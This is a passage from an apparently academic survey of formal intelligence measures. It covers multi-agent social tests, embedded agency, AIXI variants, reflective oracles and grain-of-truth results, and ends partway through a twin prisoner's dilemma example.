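The three sums run over environments μ, slots i and line-ups l, each with its own weights. R is the average reward that π gets in slot i of environment μ alongside line-up l. This formula adds two sums to the Legg-Hutter score and doesn't require the weights to come from a simplicity prior.

The weights given to the other agents can determine whether an agent scores well or badly. Suppose a chess player always beats beginners, for a reward of 1, and always loses to masters, for a reward of −1. The player scores 0.8 if beginners have 90% of the weight and masters have 10%, but −0.8 if those weights are swapped. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo suggest that an agent's weight could depend on its own social intelligence, but this requires estimating that intelligence beforehand, which brings back the circular problem.

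The formula gives credit only for reward. A generous or outgoing agent that earns little counts as sociable but not as socially intelligent.

### When is a test social?

Suppose two agents solve separate copies of the same maze, and each receives the average of the two results. Their rewards are perfectly correlated, but neither agent can tell that the other exists. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo use examples like this to show that a test needs several properties to measure anything social.

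The first is action dependency, which measures whether the tested agent acts differently when the other agents change. It compares the agent's actions in the same slot with two different line-ups, then averages over all pairs of line-ups. Reward dependency does the same for the agent's average reward, and a social test needs both. In the maze example, a better partner raises an agent's reward without changing its actions, so there is reward dependency but no action dependency.

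Anticipation is meant to capture whether an agent benefits from predicting what others will do. For an agent π and an opponent ρ, the competitive version is

½ × [reward of π against ρ − reward of π against a random agent]

The reasoning is that nobody can anticipate a random agent, so any extra reward earned against ρ rather than a random agent should come from anticipating ρ. The cooperative version compares the reward two teammates earn as a pair to the reward each earns with a random partner.

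This measure is crude, and Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo partly admit this by calling it a simplified approach. In matching pennies, which is the guessing game from Hibbard's ranking played with coins, one player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If that player always shows tails, it earns 1 per round against an opponent that always shows tails and averages 0 against a random one. Its anticipation is therefore ½, the highest value possible in this game, even though it predicts nothing.

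A good test should give different agents different scores and rank them consistently. If agent A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no ranking of the three fits the results. The test should also be valid, meaning it covers social intelligence broadly and measures little else.

### How three games fare

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo worked out these properties for several games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects either stays silent or blames the other. On their scale, both get 0.33 if both stay silent and −0.33 if both blame each other. If only one blames the other, that suspect gets 1 and the other gets −1. In their version of predator-prey, three predators have six moves to catch one prey on a four-by-four grid with obstacles. The table shows the range of values each property can take, depending on which agents take part. Some predator-prey values are estimates.

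| Property | Matching pennies | Prisoner's dilemma | Predator-prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action dependency | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Reward dependency | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Reward dependency with the best choice of other agents | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.46 to 1 |
| Correlation between players' rewards | −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| Competitive anticipation | −½ to ½ | −⅔ to ⅔ | −1 to ½ |
| Cooperative anticipation | Undefined | Undefined | −1 to 1 |
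| Strict ranking of agents | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to ½ |

The third row shows how much a good choice of agents can achieve. In the prisoner's dilemma, a designer can use one opponent that always stays silent and one that always blames. Any agent then earns at least 0.33 against the first and at most −0.33 against the second, so its reward must depend on its opponent. No choice of opponents guarantees this in matching pennies, because an agent that plays at random averages 0 against everyone. The correlation of 0 in predator-prey is misleading because it is an average of the correlations between the predators' rewards, which are 1, and those between the predators' rewards and the prey's, which are −1.

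Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo don't consider any of the three games sufficient. Matching pennies has no cooperation, and a specialised program might beat humans at it while being useless at everything else. In the prisoner's dilemma, even the most intelligent player does poorly against an opponent that always blames. Predator-prey combines competition with teamwork, but well-coordinated predators always win, so the game can't distinguish between agents above that level. A single chase is also too short to be reliable, though it is easy to repeat many times.

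The wide ranges are probably the most useful result. In all three games, a bad choice of other agents reduces action dependency to 0 for every agent that takes the test. The rules of a game alone therefore can't make a test social. A designer has to calculate the properties for a particular population, and the theory gives no rule for choosing that population.

### The dispute over "solipsistic superintelligence"

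This choice became part of a wider argument in 2026, when Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues wrote in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that most AI research treats the world as something that does not respond to the AI. They say researchers assume that the environment does not depend on the agent's policy, that it stays the same after training, and that other agents are just more things to predict. They cite Legg and Hutter's work as an example of this approach. They call an extremely capable system built on these assumptions a solipsistic superintelligence, after solipsism, the philosophical idea that only one's own mind is certain to exist.

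The opening example is an imagined evening in 2027 when three competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables while hundreds of people can't get dinner, even though every system has done well at its own objective.

Trivedi and colleagues call such optimisation self-undermining. Suppose a change of policy would raise an agent's reward by 3 if everyone else carried on as before, but the others respond in ways that lower it by 5. The change improves the agent's score on historical data but lowers its actual reward by 2. Trivedi and colleagues prove that this happens when the others' responses are harmful to the agent and strong enough. The condition about harm matters because other agents can also adapt in helpful ways, as teammates do when they learn each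 other's habits.

Genewein and colleagues reply that the tasks in the Legg-Hutter score include changing environments and every computable cooperative task, so in principle a system that approximately maximised the score would not be solipsistic. Joel Leibo is an author of both papers. Genewein and colleagues narrow the disagreement in a footnote, where they agree that avoiding solipsistic superintelligence is an important problem in practice. They expect that solving it will take more careful training and evaluation than scoring systems on mostly static tasks, as is done today.

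The reply is correct about the formula, whose environments can contain opponents and partners that learn. The word "approximately" is harder to defend. If all tasks requiring real cooperation had a combined weight of one in a thousand, a system could fail every one and still score within 0.001 of the maximum. Nobody knows the actual weight. It may not be tiny, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, and a short program might simulate natural selection for long enough to produce clever agents. But no test could wait for such a program to finish, so the sample would still lack the cooperative tasks that the formula includes.

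The two sides also mean different things by cooperation. A high Legg-Hutter score shows that an agent can cooperate when cooperation is rewarded. But many environments that reward helping a partner have a counterpart, with a description of almost the same length, that rewards harming the partner, and the best agents do well in both. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a whole society settles on good arrangements and avoids bad ones. A score based on one agent's reward doesn't measure that process, even if the test includes many cooperative tasks.

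Trivedi and colleagues also reject the idea that other agents are only a harder prediction problem. A prediction can change the behaviour it is about, as when traders exploit a pattern in share prices until it disappears. And if an agent models opponents that are also modelling it, the chain of models has to stop somewhere. These difficulties don't always make prediction impossible. Hibbard's predictor learns to predict evaders that react to its guesses, but it needs far more computation than they use, so this approach doesn't help among agents with similar resources.

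Trivedi and colleagues want to test systems against counterparties that adapt to them strategically. The designer has to decide how many levels deep the agents model one another, and which kind of equilibrium, or stable pattern of behaviour, the test is about. Scores must also be comparable between runs, systems and populations of counterparties. Trivedi and colleagues say no existing method meets all these requirements.

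Letting the other agents adapt can make scores harder to compare. If they keep what they learn from one system, the next system faces different opponents. Resetting them to the same starting state before each test would solve this while still letting them adapt during the test. The scores would then be comparable, but only relative to the population the designer chose.

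## When the agent is part of the world it is tested in

Every test so far keeps the agent outside the world, connected to it only by actions, observations and rewards. But people, robots and computer programs are part of the world. Their thinking takes time and energy, and the things around them can damage them, copy them or read their code.

### What the standard model leaves out

The Legg-Hutter score depends only on what a policy does, so computation time doesn't affect it. A chess program that takes a century over each move scores the same as one that plays the same moves in a second. AIXI is the extreme case, since an agent built to its definition would compute forever and never act, as Orseau and Ring observed in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012).

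The environment also has no access to the agent except through its actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without considering that the game might be running their brain. AIXI therefore cannot predict, even in principle, that engineers will replace part of its code or that a fire will destroy its memory.

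An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists four features of such agents. They have no well-defined input and output channels, they are smaller than their environment, they can reason about and improve themselves, and they are made of the same kind of parts as everything else. An agent smaller than its world cannot hold a complete model of it, so the true world is not among its hypotheses. This means its prior lacks a "grain of truth", and many guarantees about learning no longer apply.

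Even choosing becomes hard to define. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. If it knows its own program, it may work out that it will take the $10. The probability that it takes the $5 is then 0, so calculating what would happen if it took the $5 means dividing 0 by 0.

An agent that reasons by proof can do worse. Suppose it takes the $5 if it can prove the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0", and otherwise takes the $10. If it found a proof, it would take the $5, and the part about the $10 would then be true because, in logic, an if-statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of the statement would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a statement is true whenever it has a proof, one can prove the statement itself. Given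 enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian objected to defining rationality as always taking the best action, because finding the best action takes time. A chess program might choose the right move but take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They proposed instead to call an agent bounded-optimal if no other program for the same machine does better at the same task.

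Russell and Subramanian illustrate their results with automated mail sorting. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a letter arrives every second. A careful program reads every address correctly but needs two seconds per letter, so every other letter goes by unsorted. A quick program needs one second and reads 80% of the addresses correctly. The quick program therefore sorts more mail correctly on this machine, 80% against 50%, but the careful program would sort all of it correctly on a machine twice as fast.

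Orseau and Ring combined bounded optimality, which limits the agent's computing, with the Legg-Hutter score, which supplies the weighted class of all computable environments. In the combined measure, a program gets a fixed number of computing steps per round and a fixed number of bits for its code and memory. Along with each action, it outputs the program that will run in the next round, so it can rewrite itself, but the environment still cannot modify it.

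### An agent run by its environment

Orseau and Ring removed the barrier between the agent and its environment in two steps. They first put the agent's code and memory inside the environment. In each round the agent proposes its next program, which the environment can keep, alter or erase. A machine outside the environment, with unlimited computing power, still runs the program. They then removed this machine too, so that the environment runs the agent's program as part of its own computation.

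The agent is now a string of bits, π₁, which the environment turns into π₂, π₃ and so on. Its value is

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

The sum is over every string πₜ that the agent might become, and ρ is the probability that the environment turns the agent into that string. The utility u is a score between 0 and 1 for the history so far, and the discount factors γₜ add up to 1. The value of a history is the expected utility of the next step plus the expected value of everything after it. The best agent is the initial program π₁ of at most *l* bits with the largest V(π₁).

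The formula contains no actions or observations. The environment reads and writes the agent's bits directly, so an action is a change that spreads from those bits to the rest of the world, and an observation is a change that spreads the other way.

The length limit *l* applies only to the initial program. Without this limit, the best initial program might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret *l* as the number of bits that programmers are prepared to write. After the first step, the agent can grow as far as the environment allows. The measure needs no separate time limit, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets.

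One example uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. The agent starts as a square of cells, some of which form a pattern called its heart. Utility is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 once it is destroyed, which can happen when moving patterns called gliders hit it. Suppose the discount factors are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If an agent that does nothing keeps its heart through each step with probability 1/2, its value is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, or 1/3. An agent that dodges gliders and survives each step with probability 0.9 has a value of about 0.82.

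When the environment contains the agent's code, no agent can match all others in every environment, even in the long run. For each agent, there is an environment that detects its code and always gives it a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. In the standard model, by contrast, an environment can distinguish agents only by their actions.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. The Game of Life example somewhat supports their doubt. In a world with no gliders or anything else that can damage a heart, every agent gets the maximum value whatever the rest of its cells do. Averaging over many worlds would help, as it does in the Legg-Hutter score, but would require a utility function that makes sense in all of them. Orseau and Ring themselves say that we know too little about ρ, which stands for the universe we live in.

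Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, propose a measure for embedded agents that needs no utility function. Their agent is also a pattern in a world like the Game of Life, and the world itself serves as the reference machine. They define the agent's interactivity as

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

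Behaviour here means the agent's inputs and outputs, and the second term is the length of the shortest program that prints the agent's future behaviour when given its past behaviour. Interactivity is low for an agent that always does the same thing, because both terms are small, and for an agent that acts at random, because both terms are large. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity.

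They suggest that interactivity measures the ability to keep adapting, and call this thesis speculative. One counterexample is an agent that endlessly repeats the same random string of 1,000 bits. By their definition, its interactivity is nearly 1,000 bits over each repetition, although it learns nothing. Their practical version avoids this problem by comparing the errors of two predictors, one frozen at the current moment and one that keeps learning. Once the frozen predictor can predict the repeating string, further learning doesn't reduce the error, so the score is zero.

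Lewandowski and colleagues tested this version on agents that observed only their own actions. Agents with deep linear networks sustained their interactivity, and adding layers raised it considerably. Agents with a common type of nonlinear network did not sustain theirs.

### Dividing success by resources

In Orseau and Ring's measure, slow thinking lowers an agent's value only if the world makes it costly. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, put an explicit price on it. Goertzel's "pragmatic general intelligence" is an agent's expected success, averaged over goals and environments. The weights need not come from a simplicity prior and can reflect the situations that people or practical AI systems face. "Efficient pragmatic general intelligence" also divides each success by the resources used. As Goertzel restated it in *The General Theory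 of General Intelligence* (2021), each term of the sum has the form

weight of environment × weight of goal × probability of using Q units × V / Q

where Q combines time, memory and energy in one number.

Suppose three agents pursue the same goal:

| Agent | Success | Units used | Success per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 100 | 0.009 |
| B | 0.3 | 10 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

C scores highest, although it achieves almost nothing. Dividing by resources means that a tenfold cut in resources raises the score as much as a tenfold increase in success, and few users would accept that trade at every level.

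If computing resources are part of intelligence, as Hibbard held, dividing an agent's score by them penalises the agent for part of its intelligence. But a measure that leaves them out can favour a program that nobody could run, as Hibbard's ranking does. Giving all agents the same computing resources, as in bounded optimality, avoids both problems, although the ranking may then depend on the amount given. Goertzel later suggested treating low use of time, memory and energy as separate objectives alongside success. One agent then beats another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, so none of the three agents in the table beats another.

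### Environments that simulate the agent

*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) puts no constraint on computation but lets the environment simulate the agent. An extended environment receives the agent's program as well as the history, so it can base rewards on what the agent would do in situations that never occur. Rewinding an ordinary environment to try a different path would not have the same effect, because the agent would remember the first path.

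Alexander and colleagues use a score of the same form as Legg and Hutter's, but they sum over extended environments, with total rewards between −1 and 1. They argue that an agent needs to consider its own hypothetical behaviour to do well on average, since many rewards would otherwise look random. They therefore regard the score as a measure of self-reflection.

In the Tempting Button environment, a quarter of the rounds have a button. The agent gains 1 for pushing it and loses 1 for not pushing it. In the other rounds, the agent's action doesn't affect its reward. Instead, the environment simulates what the agent would do if there were a button, and the agent loses 1 if it would push the button and gains 1 if it wouldn't.

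| Round | Share of rounds | Always push | Never push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 25% | +1 | −1 |
| No button | 75% | −1 | +1 |
| **Average reward** | | **−0.5** | **+0.5** |

The best policy is never to push the button, even though each push earns a reward and has no later consequences. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps. Q-learning averaged −0.45, and DQN, its neural-network version, averaged −0.47. A2C and PPO, which adjust a policy directly, averaged −0.50 and −0.24. An agent that tossed a fair coin to decide whether to push would average 0, so all four did worse than chance. They learned from the visible reward for pushing, and nothing they observed linked pushing to their losses in the other rounds.

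Extended environments can also distinguish agents that behave identically in every ordinary environment. Suppose one agent always takes action a. Another does the same, except that it would take action b if the last action in its history were b, which never happens. An extended environment can simulate how an agent would respond to this impossible history and give a reward of 1 only if the response is a. Both agents always have the same Legg-Hutter score. It is debatable whether a difference that never affects what an agent does should count as a difference in intelligence.

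Alexander and colleagues use such impossible histories in a modification called the reality check. Before each action, the modified agent checks whether the past actions in its history are the ones it would have chosen. If they are, it acts as usual; otherwise, it repeats its first action from then on. In an ordinary environment the check never fails, so the modified agent behaves exactly like the original.

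The reality check helps in an environment called Ignore Rewards, which gives the agent 1 if it acts as it would have done had all its past rewards been 0, and −1 otherwise. To test this, the environment runs a simulated copy of the agent and gives it the agent's real actions with every reward set to 0. Eventually the history contains an action that the copy would not have taken without the rewards, so a copy with the reality check freezes. From then on, the environment rewards the agent's first action and punishes all others, a pattern that an ordinary learner can easily discover.

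The reality check makes no difference in Tempting Button. That environment changes only the latest observation, so the copy's past actions are all ones it would have chosen.

In an earlier version of the paper, from January 2022, Alexander and colleagues tested six agents on 25 extended environments and on the same environments with all rewards reversed. Each run lasted 100,000 steps.

| Agent | Original score | Score with reality check |
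|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 |
| Simple rule | 0.757 | 0.715 |
| Q-learning | 0.540 | 0.572 |
| DQN | 0.517 | 0.607 |
| A2C | 0.615 | 0.637 |
| PPO | 0.070 | 0.333 |

The check improved all four learning algorithms, PPO the most. But a simple rule scored highest. It takes the first action that has never led to a punishment after the current observation. This result, which Alexander and colleagues attribute to the library's lack of sophistication, makes the scores weak evidence about self-reflection.

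The later version drops this table and uses a harder task, in which the agent must balance a pole on a moving cart. In effect, the agent has several identical joysticks and is penalized unless it uses the one it would have used if all its rewards had been 0. In another variant, it must choose the joystick that a copy of itself with half the learning rate would choose. Over 10,000 attempts, the reality check significantly improved both DQN and PPO in both variants.

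The check makes the learner's hypothetical behaviour simpler, so the rewards become easier to predict. These gains do not require the learner to understand itself any better. Alexander and colleagues argue that checking one's own past actions is a form of self-reflection. They accept that the effect on the full score depends on the reference machine, because someone could also design environments that punish freezing.

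### What Wyeth and Hutter proved about AIXI

The most direct way to embed AIXI is to let its hypotheses explain its actions as well as its observations. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter define such an agent, joint AIXI, which treats actions and observations as one sequence and predicts it with Solomonoff's rule. A hypothesis can then be a single law that produces both the agent's behaviour and the world's.

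Solomonoff's guarantee does not apply here, because joint AIXI chooses its actions by a calculation too hard for any hypothesis in the mixture to perform. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

In their simple test environment, the agent outputs a bit and the environment sends the same bit back. Ordinary AIXI treats actions as given, so the hypothesis "the environment echoes the action" predicts every reply correctly and never loses weight. In joint AIXI, a hypothesis must also predict the actions. One that treats the actions as random and the replies as echoes gives each action a probability of 1/2, so it can lose weight to hypotheses that predict the actions better.

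Wyeth and Hutter use a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane to prove that an adversary can exploit this. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability the predictor assigns to the next echo does not converge to 1, and the probability it assigns to all the replies together falls towards 0.

One can partly fix the problem by rescaling the probabilities of the next bit at every step so that they add up to 1 despite the programs that stop producing output. The predictor then eventually learns every deterministic computable environment, even when an adversary picks the actions. It follows that the original predictor in the echo example keeps reserving some probability for the sequence ending, rather than coming to expect the wrong bit. Wyeth and Hutter think the fix is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but this is an open problem.

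The proved failure is narrower than the common claim that AIXI cannot cope with being embedded. The harmful sequence of actions is uncomputable, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. Joint AIXI may learn to behave well in all reasonable environments. Meulemans and colleagues also note that programs can approximate every hypothesis in the mixture from below, but probably cannot approximate joint AIXI this way. So even in a well-behaved environment, the resulting history may not match any of joint AIXI's hypotheses.

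Wyeth and Hutter have more confidence in reflective AIXI. Its hypotheses include agents as powerful as itself, which also makes it suitable for embedded agents that predict one another. It has no reason to treat its own actions as an adversary's, but it still assumes unlimited computing power.

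## Agents that predict one another

Reflective AIXI came out of a problem in game theory. If two agents are predicting each other, each must predict the other's predictions, and so on without end. An agent that stops after a few levels would be wrong about any opponent that reasons one level further. The alternative is to start with beliefs that already cover opponents with the same kind of beliefs, but such beliefs are hard to construct.

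### The grain of truth

In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who meet in the same game round after round and see all past moves. Each player has a prior over the policies the others might use, updates it by Bayes's rule after every round, and plays the best reply to what it expects. A prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the policies the others are actually using. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player's prior has a grain of truth, the players' predictions converge to the true probabilities, as Solomonoff's do for computable sources, and play eventually comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing its policy alone.

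For both players to have a grain of truth, each player's best reply must be among the policies that the other considers possible. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example that meets this condition. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, in which each can cooperate or defect. Both consider only policies that cooperate until round t, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. There is one such policy for each t, and one more that never defects first. Whatever weights a player gives to these policies, its best reply is to cooperate until a defection seems close enough and then defect forever. That reply is in the set, so both players have a grain of truth.

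The example may fail if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. A player's best reply may then be to defect, see whether the opponent forgives, and return to cooperating, which no policy in the set does. Adding this reply to the set doesn't solve the problem because, as Meulemans and colleagues explain, a larger set changes the other player's beliefs and so its best reply, which may then be missing from the first player's set. The set has to be a fixed point, meaning that it already contains the best replies to beliefs about it.

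Matching pennies illustrates the problem with a rich set of policies. If both players used deterministic policies and learned to predict each other, the matcher and the mismatcher would then both win every round, which is impossible. In 1997 the economist John Nachbar proved, roughly, that in many repeated games, if the players can learn to predict a suitably varied set of policies, their best replies are not all in that set.

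### Why AIXI cannot count on predicting another AIXI

AIXI's hypotheses are the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. They include every computable opponent, but not another AIXI. AIXI chooses an action by comparing the expected rewards of the alternatives. A program can keep improving its estimates of these rewards, but the action with the highest estimate may change, and no stage of the calculation guarantees that the current ranking is final. A relaxed AIXI that accepts nearly optimal actions is easier to approximate, but a program still can't approximate it from below.

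AIXI's hypotheses therefore don't include an environment that contains a second AIXI. The convergence theorems don't apply in that environment, and the two agents aren't guaranteed to learn to predict each other or reach a Nash equilibrium.

Enlarging the class of hypotheses AIXI considers doesn't help by itself. We could let AIXI consider programs that call an oracle, an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. But the optimal agent for that larger class would typically need a still stronger oracle, so it would again be outside the class it considers.

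### Oracles that answer questions about their own users

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues found a way to avoid this hierarchy with a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can query the same oracle. Each question is whether a program T outputs 1 on an input x with a probability greater than a number p.

| Probability that T outputs 1 | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| Greater than p | Yes |
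| Less than p | No |
| Exactly p | Yes or no at random, with any odds |

The last row prevents contradictions. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, making the answer wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the program would then always output 1. The oracle avoids the contradiction by tossing a fair coin. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, which is the case where the rules allow a random answer.

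The same thing happens in matching pennies. Suppose each player asks the oracle whether the other is more likely to play heads and then makes the winning reply. If the matcher were more likely to play heads, the mismatcher would always play tails, so the matcher would always play tails too, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out a bias towards tails. In the only consistent solution, both play heads half the time, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. Neither player can outguess the other when they share a reflective oracle, so the arms race in Hibbard's version of the game doesn't arise.

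Some programs never produce an output. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may answer as if the probability of a 1 were any fixed value from 0.3 to 0.5. This freedom limits what one can learn from the oracle, and Leike and colleagues prove that one cannot in general use reflective oracles to solve the halting problem.

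They also prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answers, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is. At stage k, the program assigns trial probabilities, in multiples of 2^(−k), to the answers to the first k questions on a list. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps and looks for contradictions. If it finds no consistent way to extend an assignment, it goes back and tries another.

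### How the class comes to contain its own best agents

With a reflective oracle, one can build the fixed point as follows:

1. The class of environments consists of everything that a program with access to the oracle can simulate. This includes all ordinary computable environments.
2. A program with the oracle can find another program's probabilities to any precision by repeated halving. If the true probability is 0.3, the oracle answers no for p = 1/2, yes for 1/4 and no for 3/8, which already places it between 0.25 and 0.375. The program can therefore also compute a weighted mixture of all the environments.
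3. To compare actions a and b, the agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (1 + V(a) − V(b))/2, where V is the expected future reward in the mixture, and asks whether this exceeds one half. If the values are equal, either action is optimal, so a random answer does no harm.
4. The optimal agent is thus a program with the oracle. Together with a computable game and other agents like it, it forms an environment in the class.

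*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states that every Bayesian agent with a prior over this class has a grain of truth, even when its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power.

Good predictions don't guarantee good choices if the players also have to learn the rules of the game. As with dogmatic priors, a player may avoid an action it wrongly believes is disastrous. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. In some of the drawn environments the feared action is safe, so the agent tries it. They prove that if all agents do this, play eventually comes within any chosen margin of a Nash equilibrium in any computable game.

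*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) corrected and completed this work. Leike and Taylor, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, also took part in the new one. According to the new paper, the earlier version had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, because it relied on Thompson sampling, whereas Kalai and Lehrer's players always make the best reply. The new proof covers such players in known repeated games and keeps the result for unknown games. Bayesian players have no reason of their own to randomise, but the oracle supplies the randomness, so their play still approaches equilibria that require it. All the policies are limit-computable.

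### Self-AIXI

An agent that can predict equally powerful agents can also predict itself. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which uses this ability to avoid planning, which AIXI does by searching through all future courses of action. Self-AIXI keeps a second mixture over policies and uses its own past actions to infer which policy it is running. For each possible action, it estimates the reward it would get if it took that action now and then behaved as it predicts it will. It then takes the action with the highest estimate.

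Each choice improves slightly on the predicted behaviour. As the agent learns to predict these improvements, its estimates include them, so one step of lookahead becomes as effective as two, then three, and so on. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) compares this to temporal-difference learning, a standard method that corrects each estimate of future reward using the next one. Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's.

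One assumption was that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers, which is again a grain of truth. Catt and colleagues didn't construct a class with this property. Wyeth and colleagues, and independently Meulemans and colleagues, have since constructed one using reflective oracles.

A second assumption was, roughly, that the agent's predicted behaviour doesn't become much worse after an unusual action. Suppose that staying put earns 0.1 per round, a single press of a button earns nothing, and two presses in a row earn 1 per round for ever. If Self-AIXI predicts that it wouldn't press a second time, the first press looks worthless, so the agent stays put and never finds out whether it would have pressed again. Catt and colleagues conjectured that only exotic classes of hypotheses would violate the assumption, but Meulemans and colleagues disproved this. For any fixed number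 of planning steps, they constructed a reference machine and a computable environment in which an agent that plans that many steps ahead never learns to act optimally, although it has a grain of truth. An agent that plans further ahead as time passes avoids the problem.

### Beliefs about whole universes

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Meulemans and colleagues combine the two in a framework called MUPI. Each hypothesis is a universe, a program that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts (observations and rewards). The simplicity prior applies to the universe as a whole. The agent updates its beliefs twice per round, first on its own action and then on the percept that follows. An ordinary Bayesian agent takes its actions as given and updates only on percepts.

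Joint AIXI also predicts actions and percepts together, but its hypotheses don't include its own behaviour. MUPI uses an oracle to include it, and Meulemans and colleagues offer two kinds. One is a reflective oracle. The other is new and answers questions about the agent's own mixture, such as whether it gives the next bit a probability above p. The new oracle doesn't have to assign outputs to programs that run for ever, so the predictions stay closer to Solomonoff's rule. However, it requires all agents to share one prior and limits how many questions each can ask per action. The agents therefore plan only a finite number of steps ahead, though that number can grow over time.

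A prior over universes can correlate an agent's policy with its environment. Suppose an agent plays one round against a stranger, and each player either always cooperates or always defects, with equal prior probability. The agent assigns probability 0.6 to the other player being a copy of itself and 0.4 to the other player's policy being independent of its own. The probability that both players cooperate is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4.

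| Agent's policy | Other's policy | Probability | If independent | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.68 bits |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0.1 | 0.25 | −1.32 bits |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0.1 | 0.25 | −1.32 bits |
| Defect | Defect | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.68 bits |

The last column uses the definition that Meulemans and colleagues give for the similarity between a policy π and an environment ν:

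S = log₂ [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ]

Here w is the prior. Under the simplicity prior, S is roughly K(π) + K(ν) − K(universe), which is the number of bits saved by describing the agent and its surroundings together. If an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe and the rules of a game take 100, a universe with two unrelated agents takes about 2,100 bits. A universe with two copies of the same agent takes about 1,100, so the similarity is about 1,000 bits. Meulemans and colleagues prove that on every reference machine, some pairs of policies and environments have arbitrarily high similarity under the simplicity prior.

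An agent that knows how it would react has evidence about how a similar agent will react, even in a situation neither has met before. Averaged over all universes according to the prior, an agent that connects the two sets of beliefs predicts at least as well as one that keeps them apart. In a particular universe it may predict worse, as it does when the stranger in the example turns out to be different.

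### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The difference matters most when an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against its twin. Meulemans and colleagues use these rewards for the agent:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 1 |

An agent that doesn't treat its choice as evidence of what the other will do assigns some fixed probability p to the other's cooperation. Cooperating is worth 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is, so two such agents both defect and each gets 1. An agent that does treat its choice as evidence, and knows that the other is an exact copy, expects both to act alike. Cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting 1, so both cooperate and each gets 2.

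The agent is less certain about the stranger from the earlier table. If the agent cooperates, the probability that the stranger does too is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

| Agent's reasoning | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice is not evidence | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.0 | Defect |
| Choice is evidence | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 | Cooperate |

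With these rewards, the second agent cooperates whenever it believes with a probability of more than one half that the other is a copy.

An agent can also come to believe that it is playing a copy of itself by playing the game. Meulemans and colleagues consider two identical agents that repeat the game, care only about the current round, and don't know at first that they are identical. Since they always make the same move, each round is evidence that they are copies. The evidence is stronger when an unrelated policy was less likely to make the same moves. In the following example, each agent starts with a probability of 0.2 that they are copies. The values in the second column are invented.

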